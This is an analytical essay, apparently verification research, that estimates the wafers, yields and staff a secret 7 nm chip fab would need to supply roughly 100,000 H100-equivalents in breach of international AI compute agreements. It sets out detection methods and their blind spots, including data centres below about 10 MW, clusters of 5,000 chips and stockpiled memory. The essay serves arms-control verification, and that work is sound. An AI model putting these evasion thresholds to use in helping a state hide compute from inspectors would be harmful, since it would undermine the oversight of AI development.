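# The minimum workforce a secret chip fab would need to produce strategically significant AI compute

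## What a secret fab is and why its staff matters

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Several proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train the most capable AI systems. They would enforce this by tracking AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for that training. A state could evade the limit by making its own accelerators in a secret fab, hidden from the other parties. Besides a building, machines, materials and power, the fab would need engineers who already know how to make advanced chips, and the state would have to find them.

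Suppose a state secretly makes 100,000 H100-equivalents in two years. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the company's most advanced AI chip of 2024. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The state uses a 7 nm-class process, about three generations behind the newest, and has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the newest chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already makes 7 nm-class accelerators for Huawei, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, even though export controls have kept EUV machines out of China.

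### The agreement that an undeclared fab would break

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one such agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and forbid any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The secret stock in the running example is more than 6,000 times that size.

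*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers a different design, a hypothetical agreement in which states report both their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. A secret fab would violate this agreement as soon as it contained unreported machines, perhaps years before it produced a usable chip. That would give a verifier a long time to find it.

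A hidden fab is in some respects worse than a hidden store of chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a production line can keep supplying new ones. For this reason, notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It recommend stricter controls on chip-making equipment than on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the parties need to hunt for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. With a hidden fab, new chips could go elsewhere, so the parties would have to keep searching for secret data centres indefinitely.

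Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because plants of the necessary size and complexity are infeasible to build in secret. They think this will probably remain true for some years. As AI training becomes more efficient, a violation will require less compute, so a smaller fab will be enough. Even then, they argue, a fab will be easier to find than the data centre it supplies, so detection of secret data centres will fail before detection of secret fabs.

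The evidence that the chip industry is concentrated applies mostly to its leading edge, where ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV machines and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. A 7 nm-class fab without EUV needs neither company as a continuing supplier. It would still depend on advanced packaging and on high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor), which only three firms make in quantity. How much less difficult a secret fab would be at 7 nm is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how many people the fab needs.

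### How a fab makes a chip, and who does what

Production begins when the chip's designers send the fab a file with the physical layout of each layer. Specialists turn the layout into photomasks, plates that act as stencils for light. The wafers, normally 300 mm across, arrive polished and extremely pure, and the fab builds the circuit up on them layer by layer.

In deposition, a machine lays a thin film of insulator, conductor or semiconductor over the whole wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. In lithography, ultraviolet light shines through a photomask onto the resist, and a developing chemical then leaves a pattern of gaps in it. Etching removes the film under the gaps, and the fab then strips off the remaining resist. An implantation machine fires atoms of other elements into parts of the silicon to change how those parts conduct electricity.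 Polishing with a chemical slurry removes excess material and leaves a flat surface for the next layer. Between these steps, the fab repeatedly cleans the wafer, inspects it for defects and checks that lines have the right width and position. The fab repeats this cycle to form the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. IAPS counts hundreds of steps in all.

A fab without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography needs more process steps. It must use deep ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is too long to print the finest 7 nm-class patterns in one exposure. It therefore splits a single layer over several exposures, with extra deposition and etching in between, and must align each exposure with the previous one to within a few nanometres.

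The finished wafers usually go to another plant, where machines cut them into dies, the rectangles of silicon that each carry one chip, then test the dies and package the good ones. Packaging is demanding for an AI accelerator such as the H100, whose processor TSMC mounts in one package with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The packaged chips go through a final test at extreme temperatures and voltages. A secret programme would have to hide this work too, or pass its dies off as somebody else's.

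Machines do nearly all the handling inside the fab. According to IAPS, people are left with oversight, maintenance and improvement, and in practice most of that work falls to three kinds of engineer. A process engineer sets the recipe for a manufacturing step and corrects it when results drift. For an etch, the recipe includes the gases, pressure, electrical power and duration. An equipment engineer keeps the machines running and within specification, with technicians doing much of the hands-on repair. A yield engineer works to raise yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to use, by tracing failed dies to their cause and getting it fixed.

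A hypothetical but ordinary fault shows how the jobs fit together. Dies near the edge of some wafers start to fail. The yield engineer compares maps of the failures with the log of which machine handled which wafer, and finds that every bad wafer passed through the same chamber of the same etching machine. The equipment engineer opens the chamber and replaces a worn ring. The new ring makes the chamber etch slightly faster, so the process engineer shortens the recipe and runs test wafers until the measurements are right. The machine returns to production only after these tests. If no one on site can do the yield engineer's job, the fab keeps making bad wafers and its staff don't know why.

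Because chipmaking takes so many steps, such faults can leave a fab with all the right machines producing almost no working chips. If a process has 500 steps and each one ruins one die in a thousand, about 61% of dies survive. If each step ruins one die in a hundred, fewer than 1% survive. In practice, losses are not spread evenly, and a few difficult steps cause most of them.

### Why experience is scarce

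Much of what these engineers know is not in any manual. The maker of an etching machine can teach a customer to operate it, but engineers learn which small drifts in that machine will matter forty steps later in a particular 7 nm process by working on a line that runs it. Only a handful of companies have ever run a 7 nm process, and their recipes are trade secrets. Learning is also slow. A wafer spends about two or three months in an advanced fab, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait weeks to see whether the finished transistors are any better.

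Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. That timescale applies to wholly new ways of making chips, and would overstate the difficulty for a state copying a process already in use, especially if it can draw on people who have worked on that process. Such a state is limited by how many of these people it has and how many it can move from their current work.

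The amount governments will pay for experienced engineers gives some idea of how scarce they are. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a secret Chinese project to reverse-engineer ASML's machines with the help of engineers recruited from Western firms. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, which relays the investigation, reports that chip specialists who return from abroad are offered housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, up to about $700,000. One recruit had been head of light source technology at ASML. TechSpot also reports that about 100 young engineers take apart and rebuild components while cameras record their workstations. The project builds machines and does not run a fab, so its headcount is not a direct estimate of the staff a fab would need. It does suggest that a state can spread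 a few veterans over a larger number of beginners, which would reduce the number of experts it lacks but probably slow the learning.

### What verification researchers have proposed

Baker distinguishes three ways for a state to make AI chips in secret. It could under-report the output of a declared fab, install undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. In the first two cases, inspectors can put instruments on the machines, check the floor plan for hidden rooms, and permanently monitor what passes through the gates. For an undeclared fab, where inspectors have no known site to monitor, Baker lists three other methods. States would look for signs of construction using national technical means, which are their own satellites and other intelligence tools. They would monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs for undeclared purchases of machines or materials.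 They would also settle suspicions through challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at short notice. Interviews and tips from human sources would supplement the methods used in all three cases.

Each of the three has a weak point in the running example. A state may have bought its machines before the agreement took effect, in which case the supplier's recent sales would not include them, though the state would still need spare parts and chemicals. Construction is easy to miss inside an industrial site that already has cleanrooms. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. They work as one fab, but US export rules treat them as two and place only one under sanctions. A verifier who relied on building-by-building declarations could also mistake one fab for two.

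Challenge inspections require a prior suspicion, which in the nuclear field has usually come from intelligence. Baker counts four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers from the Security Council after the country lost a war.

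Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about fabs. They judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. This judgement is a note in a long table of mechanisms, and they have low confidence in most of the table's feasibility ratings. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may be right, but this is an expert impression, and they don't estimate how many people would be in a position to blow the whistle.

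Another of their warnings matters more for estimating the workforce. Their adversary is a state prepared to spend billions of dollars, and they caution against assuming that it would use the methods companies use to save money. A commercial fab with a 20% yield would go bankrupt, but a secret one could throw away four of every five dies if the rest were enough. It could also accept idle machines and slow repairs if that meant fewer workers. Staffing figures from commercial fabs are therefore a starting point, and the true minimum may be well below them.

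### Counting the engineers

Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking the experts themselves. They estimate that "hundreds to thousands" of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest checking that none of them is working on a covert national project. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher is the first author of both. Five include whistleblower protections, and three include fab inspections.

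Their proposal amounts to a watch list of named individuals. Workforce accounting uses totals instead. A verifier estimates how many skilled chip engineers a country should have, counts how many hold declared jobs, and checks whether any are missing. The estimate would start with past employment, add new graduates and arrivals from abroad, and subtract people who have retired, emigrated or changed profession. Nuclear inspectors already reason this way about uranium and plutonium. Baker observes that if material has left its declared use and no declared facility can account for it, inspectors may infer that an undeclared facility exists.

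Engineers are harder to account for than uranium because they change careers, and a government can list an engineer as working at a declared fab while he works somewhere else. Accounting for them is still useful because it does not depend on a satellite passing overhead at the right moment or on the state making purchases after the agreement begins, and a state cannot stockpile experienced engineers. The method has a detection threshold, which is the smallest number of missing engineers that a verifier can distinguish from ordinary counting error. A crew smaller than that would escape detection.

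Whether a clandestine fab could stay below the threshold depends on the minimum staff it needs, and searches found no published estimate of that number. The closest figure is Scher and Thiergart's "hundreds to thousands", but it covers the supply of experts in three professions combined, so it is little help in estimating how many a single fab would use.

Estimating the minimum workforce starts with the amount of secret compute that would matter for training a frontier AI system. Dividing that amount by the compute that one wafer's working accelerators provide gives the number of wafers needed, and dividing that number by the months available gives the size of the fab. That size determines how many people are needed in two groups: the operating crew, which runs the production line day and night, and the development crew, which takes the process from its first wafers to a usable yield. Neither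 group shrinks in proportion to output, because even a very small fab needs someone who understands each kind of machine. The total also includes people who work outside the cleanroom. It can then be compared with the detection threshold and used to estimate the chance that someone reveals the project.

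## Choosing how much secret compute would matter

An analyst could define a strategically significant amount of compute as the hardware for a single frontier training run, a fixed share of the world's AI compute, or some multiple of the agreement's limit. Depending on the definition, the threshold ranges from a few hundred to about a million H100-equivalents.

### Enough chips for one training run

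A state that hides a fab presumably wants to train a model that the agreement forbids. The hardware for that run follows from a short formula:

chips = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100%, mainly because chips wait for data from memory and one another. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training.

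The size of the run is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish how much compute they use. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, published in mid-2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 500 times the size of the largest run to date, which implies that the largest run at the time used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore a frontier run by the standards of 2025, though the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger.

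If the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, and the run needs about 165,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips needed is inversely proportional to the length of the run. A 30-day run would need about 551,000, a six-month run 92,000, and a one-year run 45,000. A secret project with no product to launch might well accept a slow run, although its methods would become outdated in the meantime and the other parties would have longer to find it.

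The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes.

| Size of training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | H100-equivalents for one year | Time with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 330 | 90 | 8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 900 | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 9,100 | 33 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 165,000 | 45,000 | 165 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 331,000 | 91,000 | 11 months |
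| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.65 million | 453,000 | 4.5 years |

The speed assumptions matter about as much as the run length. Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training runs assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast. With these assumptions, the 100-day run needs only about 58,000 chips. But the formula counts only the final run. A developer also uses compute on experiments and failed runs, and a secret project that could not copy its methods from others would need a lot for both.

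How much a covert project could copy depends on the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of a proposal for a US–China deal, gives a rough personal estimate that 38% of AI progress would leak to covert projects in usable form if developers had to publish their algorithms and training code, and 7% if governments guarded them tightly. If leaked research made training three times as efficient, 55,000 chips would do the work of 165,000.

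### A share of the world's compute

The ability to complete a single training run is a poor measure of strategic significance if everybody else is training much larger models. Epoch AI calculates that a government-led American project could carry out a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027. A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 180 years to do the same run. A secret fab of this size is a strategic threat only while an agreement limits the other parties, which is a reason to compare its output with the compute they have.

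Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. The running example of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5% of that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the same 100,000 would be about 5% of China's stock.

The most detailed public model of a covert project also expresses secret compute as a share of the world total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. In this scenario, the United States and China put AI chips in data centres that both can audit, raise the permitted level of AI capability together, and delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement estimates that China could keep 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute out of the deal (80% interval). It assumes that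 China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins, that both sides act competently, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the median as roughly 0.5% and suggests that an American project could probably divert a similar amount.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, uses a hidden share of 1.5%, just above the top of that interval. Even then, the group calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its author's estimate of around 20% for the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to and so forces the parties to act. The two estimates are compatible only if the decade is a central estimate with a wide spread.

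The median share in this model happens to match the running example, but only against the 2025 stock. Plan A lets declared compute grow, because inspectors can watch chips more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by early 2029, and one branch gives the covert project some 500,000 of them. The fab's 100,000 would be 0.05% of the world total, a tenth of the share that China might manage by hiding chips it already owned. Under an agreement that froze the world's stock, the same 100,000 would remain a constant share for as long as the freeze lasted. Anyone who sets a threshold as a share of world compute therefore has to specify the year and the agreement.

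### A multiple of the agreement's limit

A verifier may prefer to start from the treaty's compute limit, since any training run above it is a violation regardless of what other countries are doing. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the strictest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. About 330 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in 100 days, and the stock in the running example would reach it in eight hours.

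The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, is well matched to the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster takes almost six years to reach that level, though it passes 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about three weeks.

Yet nobody would build a fab to make 330 chips. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 330 would cost around $10 million. A state that wanted so few would buy them through a front company or leave them out of its declaration. The main weakness of the treaty limit as a yardstick for a fab is that it marks the smallest illegal amount of compute, which is far below the smallest amount worth making in secret.

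Other proposals allow more compute, but even under a permissive one, the 100,000 chips in the running example would bring a state to the limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a ceiling on training compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The two with the 10^27 ceiling also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. At an H100's peak of 10^15, those caps correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 chips, so the running example would reach the higher cap by itself. It could also complete a training run at the 10^27 ceiling in about eleven months.

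### Hiding the chips once they exist

The chips also have to run somewhere, and a state gains little from a secret fab if it cannot hide the chips it makes. Koopmanschap and Barten examine which detection methods still work for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually identify it by its cooling equipment, because a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, which is enough to hold the chips, rarely has an array of cooling towers beside it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the installation fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

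Their dividing line of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source classifier of satellite images. The classifier missed four data centres in its sample, all smaller than 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. For a state that deliberately conceals its sites, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

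A state could also spread the chips out. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to train one model across many distant clusters of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Twenty such clusters would hold all the chips in the running example, and each would fall below the 10-megawatt threshold. A 7 nm-class chip does less work per watt than an H100, so the state's sites would draw somewhat more. Each extra site would also need its own staff, power connection and cover story.

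This puts a practical limit on how much compute the fab should aim to produce. Far above 100,000 H100-equivalents, the data centres would probably reveal the project even if the fab did not.

### Chips the state already has

Smuggling is another source of undeclared compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up known cases of chip diversion and corrects for undetected ones. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each sells. The weakest input is the share of diverted compute that is detected, for which the analysts' median guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%.

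Single cases of alleged chip diversion are as large as the fab's entire output. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported chips worth about another 111,000 H100-equivalents that were apparently not in its data centres. Neither allegation is proven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

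Shipping records capture much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, which buys fewer than a thousand H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. C4ADS thinks this is almost certainly an undercount.

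Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Many presumably sit in ordinary commercial data centres, and a government that joined an agreement could declare them or keep some back. Koopmanschap and Barten instead estimate how many chips could be hidden by subtracting those that can be traced from the world total. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the rest and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Two years of output from the secret fab would be a tenth of that.

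So a state with a large hidden stockpile has little immediate use for a fab. But chips wear out, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. According to Scher and Thiergart, performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a four-year-old chip uses more than six times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. A secret 7 nm fab would not keep up with that trend, but it could replace chips that failed.

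As a rough illustration, suppose a fifth of the chips in any hidden stock fail or stop being worth their electricity each year. A state that had hidden all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have about 216,000 left after five years and 71,000 after ten. A fab making 50,000 a year, the rate in the running example, would have built up a working stock of about 168,000 after five years and 223,000 after ten, overtaking the stockpile in the sixth year. The smuggled stockpile is therefore the greater danger under an agreement that lasts three or four years, but new production eventually matters more under the one that Scher and colleagues propose, which might last for decades.

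Stockpiled parts complicate the comparison. *The H20 Problem*, published by the American think tank IFP, reports that Huawei stored up both chip dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. Finished dies can substitute for a fab's output, since the state only has to package them. Stored memory makes a fab more useful, because the fab would otherwise have to get it from one of a handful of suppliers. A standard H100 has five working memory stacks, so at that rate 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 500,000. A verifier who knew the size of the memory stockpile could calculate an upper limit on the compute the fab could deliver.

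### The running example and two alternatives

For the running example, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable threshold, though half or twice as many would also be reasonable. That is enough to complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in five and a half months, and to exceed any of the proposed ceilings on training compute within a year. It is about half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and at the upper end of what a determined state might conceal at one site.

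The main weakness of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP threshold is that frontier training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If that growth continued until the agreement began, a run of that size would no longer be remarkable. An agreement signed in 2029 would need a higher threshold, unless it also set AI capabilities back.

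The two-year period affects the size of the fab as much as the number of chips does. If the state took four years, it could halve the monthly output, but its first chips would be ageing before the last ones arrived. Taking one year would double the required monthly output and presumably the difficulty of hiding the plant. Two years is a compromise. The period begins once the fab is producing working chips at a steady rate, so it excludes construction and the effort to reach a usable yield. If the state used each chip as soon as it was ready, the growing stock would perform about 10^27 operations over the two years, which would be useful for experiments even if no single run could use all of it.

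The lower case is a fab that produces 10,000 H100-equivalents in two years. In 100 days, these chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well short of the frontier but thirty times the threshold for the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A fab this small is worth building mainly if inspectors have already found the state's hidden chips, or if better algorithms have made small runs dangerous. The higher case is 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the covert project in the Plan A branch. These could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, though their data centres would be very hard to hide.

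Spread evenly over 24 months, the running example requires about 4,200 H100-equivalents a month, compared with roughly 420 in the lower case and 21,000 in the higher one. The number of wafers needed depends on die size and yield.

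## From target compute to wafers per month

Converting 4,200 H100-equivalents a month into wafers requires knowing how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of them work (the yield), what share of chips survive packaging, and how much computing each chip does. Yield matters most because plausible values for it can change the answer more than tenfold.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². Dividing that by the area of a die gives too high a number, because rectangles cannot fill a circle. Engineers commonly use this approximation:

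dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the area of one die in square millimetres. The term after the minus sign estimates how many dies the curved edge cuts off. The H100's processor measures 814 mm². Dividing the wafer's area by this gives 86.8 dies, and subtracting 23.4 for the edge leaves 63 whole dies.

*100x Defect Tolerance*, a blog post by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, counts 72 dies of this size per wafer. That looks high, since a real count also has to allow for cutting lanes, an unusable rim and test sites, all of which TechInsights includes in its die calculator. The difference is about 14%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in yield.

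### How many of them work

The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, independently of one another, and that a single defect ruins a die. The share of dies with no defect then follows the Poisson distribution:

yield = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Under this formula, doubling the area squares the yield, so if half of all 400 mm² dies work, only a quarter of 800 mm² dies will.

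A mature process has about 0.1 defects per cm². *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) cites 0.09 for TSMC's 7 nm process and estimates that around 60% of 510 mm² dies work. At 0.1 defects per cm², 44% of H100-sized dies work, or 28 per wafer. At 0.5, under 2% work, or about one per wafer.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a shower of particles may put ten defects on one die and leave its neighbours clean, so more dies survive than the Poisson formula predicts. For this reason *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses the negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors built from several dies, writes as:

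yield = (1 + A × D ÷ c)^(−c)

A small value of c means strong clustering, and as c grows the yield approaches the Poisson figure. The choice of model makes little difference when the average die has less than one defect, but a large difference for big dies on an immature process, which is what a new secret fab would be making. With c = 3 and 0.5 defects per cm², the negative binomial model gives an 814 mm² die a yield of about 8%, more than four times the Poisson figure. The value of c is uncertain, and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a range for both c and defect density.

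Chipmakers can also rescue dies that have defects. An AI processor consists largely of identical cores, so a maker can test each core, permanently switch off the faulty ones and sell the chip with the rest. An H100 die has 144 cores and Nvidia normally enables 132, so up to 12 can be faulty. This costs every chip about 8% of its potential speed. In exchange, a defect in a core no longer ruins the die. Cerebras calculates that 72 H100-sized dies at 0.1 defects per cm² would have about 59 defects between them. If each defect disabled one core of 6.2 mm², the area Cerebras gives, the loss would be 0.6% of the silicon. (A core must in fact be smaller than that, since 144 of them would not fit on the die, so the loss would be smaller too.)

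Switching off cores does not help when a defect hits circuits that the whole chip shares, such as the connections to memory. If the cores cover 60% of an 814 mm² die, defects in the other 326 mm² can still ruin it, so its yield is roughly that of a 326 mm² die. The last column of the table uses this assumption.

| Defects per cm² | Poisson yield | Working dies per wafer (Poisson) | Negative binomial yield (c = 3) | Poisson yield with faulty cores switched off |
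|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 28 | 49% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | 27% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5 | 17% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1 | 8% | 20% |

A state that designed its accelerator for a bad process, with many small cores and plenty of spares, could get about 12 usable dies from each wafer even at 0.5 defects per cm².

### The running example with a Huawei chip

The best-documented 7 nm-class accelerator designed for production without EUV is Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each contains two dies of about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI. The dies are large partly because SMIC's process is less refined than TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that the SMIC-made die in the earlier 910B is considerably bigger than the TSMC-made die it replaced, and suggests that lower transistor density may be the reason. According to TrendForce, the 910C reportedly performs about 800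 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's peak is 989 trillion, so one 910C counts as 0.8 H100-equivalents.

In early 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that nearly 40% of the Ascend 910Cs made on SMIC's 7 nm process worked, with a target of 60% (cited in Tsai and Li, *Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*). According to TrendForce, the yield had been 20% a year earlier. More chips are lost in packaging, where Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80%.

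According to the formula, a wafer holds 80 dies of 665 mm². At a 40% yield, 32 of them work, enough for 16 packages of two dies each. A fifth of these are lost in packaging, and the remaining 12.8 together provide 10.2 H100-equivalents. Producing 4,200 H100-equivalents a month therefore takes about 410 wafer starts a month, or 9,800 wafers over two years.

This assumes the fab tests its dies before packaging and discards the bad ones. If it paired dies at random, both would work in only 16% of packages, and the requirement would rise to about 1,000 wafers a month. A packaging failure also destroys two good dies and the memory attached to them, so a secret programme has good reason to be careful at this stage even if it is careless with wafers.

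Public production estimates roughly agree with these results. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield could make 400,000 910Cs. That is eight chips per wafer, which matches the formula at 20% before packaging losses. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. At 32 working dies per wafer, a million dies a year would take about 2,600 wafers a month, or 6% of the capacity they estimate for the end of 2025. These checks support the arithmetic more than the inputs, since all of these estimates may draw on the same industry sources.

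The 40% yield is the weakest input. It comes from unnamed sources and may refer to either single dies or finished chips. If it already includes packaging losses, the requirement falls to about 330 wafers a month. It is also unclear which factory made the chips, and a good yield on TSMC dies would be little evidence of SMIC's yield. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found dies made by TSMC, and Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these in breach of export controls.

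A rough cross-check on SMIC's yield gives a lower figure. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin phone processors work, which implies 0.26 defects per cm² and a yield of 18% for a 665 mm² die. At that yield, the running example needs about 920 wafers a month. However, the 70% is an assumption, and it doesn't account for rescued cores.

Chips may also perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the AI company DeepSeek found the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Software is partly responsible. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

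A state might cope with a poor yield by making smaller dies. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. A wafer holds 143 of these dies, and 58% of them would work at the defect density that gives the 910C a 40% yield. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, performs about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100.

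| Chip and assumptions | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| 950, defect density as in the 910C's 40% case | 16.7 | 250 |
| 910C, 60% yield | 15.4 | 270 |
| 910C, 40% yield | 10.2 | 410 |
| 910C, 40% yield, 60% of an H100's performance | 7.7 | 540 |
| 910C, 20% yield | 5.1 | 810 |
| 910C, 20% yield, 60% of an H100's performance | 3.8 | 1,090 |
| 950, 0.5 defects per cm² | 3.9 | 1,070 |
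| 910C, 0.5 defects per cm² | 0.9 | 4,500 |

A few hundred wafer starts a month is therefore a fair central estimate, and about a thousand is a cautious one. The fab would need more than a thousand only if it made large dies on a process that had barely begun to work. Smaller dies cut the penalty from defects to a quarter, though SMIC makes the 950 on a denser process than the 910C, and that denser process probably starts with more defects. How fast a secret fab could reduce its defects depends mainly on its engineers.

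Wafer requirements for the other targets scale in proportion. With 910Cs at a 40% yield, 10,000 H100-equivalents in two years would take about 40 wafers a month, and 500,000 would take about 2,000.

### The memory and the silicon underneath

Each 910C carries 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory in eight stacks. The running example needs 125,000 finished chips, so it needs a million stacks, twice as many as H100s with the same total computing capacity would use. If a failed package also ruins its memory, the programme needs 1.25 million stacks, or 20 million GB. With the smaller-memory version of the 950DT, which uses four stacks of 24 GB, it would need about a million stacks.

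Chinese buyers have acquired enough high-bandwidth memory from abroad to supply the programme. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, mostly acquired in the weeks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and the programme would need about a tenth of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026, so a state would have had to set some aside already or divert new production. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. The programme would take 625,000 a year, nearly a third of that output, and a verifier who audited CXMT would probably notice the gap. The share will shrink as production grows, since Epoch AI models CXMT's high-bandwidth memory capacity tripling between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

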